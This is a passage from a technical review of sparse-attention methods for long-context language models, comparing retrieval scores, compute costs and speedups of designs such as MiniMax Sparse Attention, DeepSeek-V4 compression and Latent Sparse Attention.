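However, the retrieval score is hard to interpret because RULER has three multi-key tasks of differing difficulty, and the paper doesn't specify which it used. The easiest hides a few similar pairs in ordinary prose, while the other two fill the whole text with such pairs. The overall scores in the table match an average over eight tasks, which leaves room for only one multi-key task. Lai and colleagues list "closing the residual long-context retrieval gap" as future work, and suggest longer training with sparse attention, a larger budget when the model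 is in use, or a more elaborate scoring function.

### Learned selection against a trained window

Comparing MSA with full attention shows how little MSA loses, but not how much of its success comes from choosing tokens by content, because a model trained with a sliding window might also adapt. Appendix B of *MiniMax Sparse Attention* tests this by training a sliding-window version of the 10-billion-parameter model. This version has no indexer, and each query attends to the first block and the most recent tokens. It has the same token budget as MSA and needs the same amount of computation, but selects tokens by position instead of content.

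The test measured perplexity on texts from agent tasks. Both versions improved with training, but the window version had higher perplexity throughout. This is direct evidence for input-dependent selection, since each version could adapt to its attention pattern during training. But the appendix shows the result only as curves and includes no retrieval test for the window version, and perplexity is a poor measure of retrieval.

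In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) ran the missing retrieval test at a much smaller scale. They trained five versions of a model with about 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on the same data, first on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,000 tokens, then on 12 billion in texts of 128,000. In each version, six of the 24 layers use attention and the rest are recurrent. Among the sparse versions, which all attend to about 2,560 tokens, PISA searches a tree of blocks and N-LSA selects groups of similar keys. The HellaSwag benchmark tests common sense on short texts.

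| Attention | HellaSwag | Loss at 128K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 32K | RULER, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45.6 | 1.085 | 53.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
| Sliding window | 45.2 | 1.154 | 26.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| NSA | 45.8 | 1.117 | 39.4 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| PISA | 45.5 | 1.100 | 56.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| N-LSA | 45.5 | 1.085 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |

Training with window attention did not solve the retrieval problem. At 128,000 tokens, the model's perplexity is only about 7% higher than with full attention, but its RULER score is less than a tenth as high. Its recurrent layers can in principle carry information over any distance, but they did not make up for the limited window.

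Learned selection isn't enough by itself either. NSA and PISA select by content and lose about half of the full-attention score, while N-LSA loses 7%. NSA and PISA score each block of 64 consecutive tokens by a single summary, and a model trained this way can evidently still miss a matching key within a block. N-LSA instead groups tokens with similar keys, with an average of eight tokens per group.

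N-LSA also shows that a separate imitation loss isn't always necessary. It has no separate indexer and compares queries directly with averages of the main attention's keys, which next-token prediction already trains. In MiniMax's failed version, the indexer had its own queries and keys, which needed their own training signal. This difference could explain why next-token prediction was enough for N-LSA but not for MiniMax's version, though the models also differ greatly in size.

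### Compressing tokens before selecting them

DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, reduces both the cache size and the number of scores by merging tokens before scoring them. It alternates two kinds of layer. In compressed sparse attention, every four tokens produce one cache entry, and the indexer selects among these entries with the same formula as in V3.2. It selects 1,024 entries in the larger model, V4-Pro, and 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. In heavily compressed attention, every 128 tokens produce one entry, and each query attends to all of the entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens without compression.

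At 1,048,576 tokens, a layer of the first kind has 262,144 entries, and V4-Pro reads 0.4% of them. A layer of the second kind has 8,192 entries. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, although V4-Pro is the larger model.

V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion training tokens. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, after briefly training the indexer, and kept it for the rest of the 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro used full attention for longer.

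DeepSeek tested retrieval with MRCR, in which the model reproduces one of several similar passages, and with CorpusQA, which asks questions about large collections of documents. These are the scores at 1 million tokens:

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, longest reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

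V4-Pro's MRCR score is stable up to 128,000 tokens and declines beyond that. Its results are competitive with those of other models from early 2026, but they don't isolate the effect of sparse attention, because there is no version of V4-Pro with full attention. The large gain from reasoning is also hard to interpret, because reasoning may help the model count the similar passages, or it may give the indexer more chances to find the right one.

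With compression, unlike with selection alone, it is unclear whether the model can still copy a random string exactly, because each entry is a weighted average of token vectors and averaging can lose information. An entry is large enough to hold the information, since four tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carry at most 68 bits and an entry has room for more than 4,000.

The averaging is also flexible. The model learns separate weights for each of an entry's 512 coordinates, and these weights can depend on a token's place in its group. It could therefore reserve some coordinates for the first token and others for the second, and lose little information. But it has to learn to do so, and training on ordinary text rarely rewards exact recall of four arbitrary tokens. The heavily compressed layers are less promising for exact recall because, at 50 tokens per pair, one of their entries would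 have to represent about two and a half pairs from a key-value list.

An identifier of 23 tokens spans about six or seven of the lightly compressed entries. To copy it without error, the model would have to select those entries and work out at each step which of the merged tokens comes next. MRCR can't show whether the model manages this, because its passages are ordinary language and an answer with a few wrong words still earns most of the points. A better test would be to run InfiniteBench's key-value task on two versions of one model, with and without compression.

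### The cost of the search

These designs keep the main attention at a fixed budget, so its cost per token stops growing. The indexer still scores the whole text for every query. Lai and colleagues give the number of operations for a text of $N$ tokens as

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_q d_h N^2,\qquad F_{\text{MSA}}=H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}N^2+4H_q d_h N k B_k .$$

The first term of $F_{\text{MSA}}$ is the search and the second is attention over $k$ blocks of $B_k$ tokens. In their model $H_q$ is 64, $H_{kv}$ is 4, the head dimension $d_h$ is 128 and $kB_k$ is 2,048. With an index dimension $d_{\text{idx}}$ of 128, the formula reproduces the 28.4-fold reduction that they report at 1 million tokens. Here is the calculation per token at three lengths, in millions of operations:

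| Text length | Full attention | Search | Sparse attention | Reduction | Share of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 2,147 | 67 | 67 | 16.0× | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 537 | 67 | 28.4× | 89% |
| 10,485,760 | 171,799 | 5,369 | 67 | 31.6× | 99% |

The search for which tokens to read takes 1/32 of the arithmetic of full attention, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of 32, however few tokens the main attention reads. At 1 million tokens, the search is already eight ninths of the remaining work, so longer texts hardly improve the saving.

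At 1 million tokens, the measured speedups were 14.2 times for prefill and 7.6 times for decoding. These are below the theoretical speedups because sorting the scores, gathering the queries that selected each block, and accessing memory less regularly all take extra time.

Other models have the same bottleneck. Kubicek and colleagues tested a layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model whose indexer scores groups of four tokens, and found that the search took 98% of the layer's prefill time on texts of 10 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4's compression also cuts the number of scores to a quarter, but *SPIN* (2026) points out that the number still grows in proportion to the length of the text. SPIN uses the scores from earlier decoding steps to predict which blocks the indexer can ignore. It raised DeepSeek-V4's output by 13.9% while skipping 57% of the blocks.

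### Searching groups of similar keys

LongCat Recall Sparse Attention, from the Chinese company Meituan, speeds up the search in DeepSeek Sparse Attention without replacing its scoring formula. It organizes the indexing keys as the text arrives:

1. It collects keys in batches of 1,024 consecutive tokens and splits each batch into groups of eight keys that point in similar directions.
2. It stores the average key of each group and packs eight groups into a page of 64 tokens.
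3. For each query, it scores the group averages. A page gets the score of its best group.
4. It scores every token in the best pages individually, along with the first 64 tokens, the latest 512 and any that are not yet in a group. The 2,048 highest-scoring tokens go to the main attention.

For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the model scores 131,072 group averages instead of a million keys. At this length, selection was 4.7 times as fast as in DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and the whole model ran almost twice as fast. At 64,000 tokens, the whole model was only about 13% faster.

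Average scores on the ten tasks from the earlier comparison fell by less than 0.1 points, to 45.04 on Qwen3-4B and 41.85 on Hunyuan-7B. These tasks are a weak test of retrieval, but Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention weight the faster search preserves. They used DeepSeek Sparse Attention's selection as the reference and left out the first tokens and the window. Grouping similar keys kept 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points more of the weight than grouping consecutive keys. Using one average per page instead of eight reduced the share kept by 1.1 points at 64,000 tokens and 3.9 points at 1 million. Even with a trained indexer, a search that averages dissimilar keys misses some of the tokens the indexer would have chosen, and it misses more of them in longer texts.

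Latent Sparse Attention scores groups of tokens rather than individual ones. D-LSA, the version for models that are already trained, adds a small projection to each layer that shortens queries and keys to 64 numbers. Kubicek and colleagues train only these projections, on 352 million tokens, to imitate the model's attention weights. D-LSA then groups similar keys within every 512 tokens, about eight tokens to a group. For each query, it scores the group averages and selects tokens from the highest-scoring groups until it has 2,048 or 4,096, depending on the model and the length of the text.

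On GLM-5.3-Flash, this made prefill in one attention layer 3.5 times as fast as the model's own sparse attention at 1 million tokens, and 22.7 times as fast at 10 million. The speedup for the whole model was smaller. On eight H200 GPUs, the wait for the first token at 1 million tokens fell by less than a tenth, from 18.1 seconds. At 10 million tokens, it fell from 7.5 minutes to 3.4. For Qwen-3.8-27B, which normally uses full attention in its attention layers, the wait fell from 76 minutes to about 8.

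D-LSA's accuracy held up well up to 1 million tokens, staying within 5 points of full attention on Qwen-3.8-27B and within 3 points of the original sparse attention on GLM-5.3-Flash. Between 2 and 5 million tokens, the gap on GLM-5.3-Flash grew to as much as 8 points. A new test by Kubicek and colleagues hides invented facts in a collection of recent scientific papers. At 10 million tokens, D-LSA scored 56.7 on questions that link two papers, compared with 76.7 for GLM-5.3-Flash's own attention. Kubicek and colleagues note that the original attention had an advantage because it was trained together with the model, whereas D-LSA was added afterwards without changing the rest of the model.

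Both methods reduce the number of scores by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the text's length. A tree avoids this by arranging the groups into larger groups. The search starts at the top and follows only the best branches, so the number of scores per query grows with the logarithm of the length. *Recursive Sparse Attention* uses such a tree and reports prefill 3.2 times and decoding 3.8 times as fast as full attention at 524,000 tokens. But wrongly rejecting a branch near the top excludes everything below it. At 10 million tokens, D-LSA's RULER score on GLM-5.3-Flash was 55.8 with a tree and 66.8 when it scored every group. Kubicek and colleagues expect the tree to save prefill time only beyond 10 million tokens.

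At 10 million tokens, every method scored at most 5 out of 100 on RULER's two harder multi-key tasks, which most closely resemble key-value retrieval. This includes Qwen-3.8-27B with full attention, which was running far beyond the length its developers advertise.
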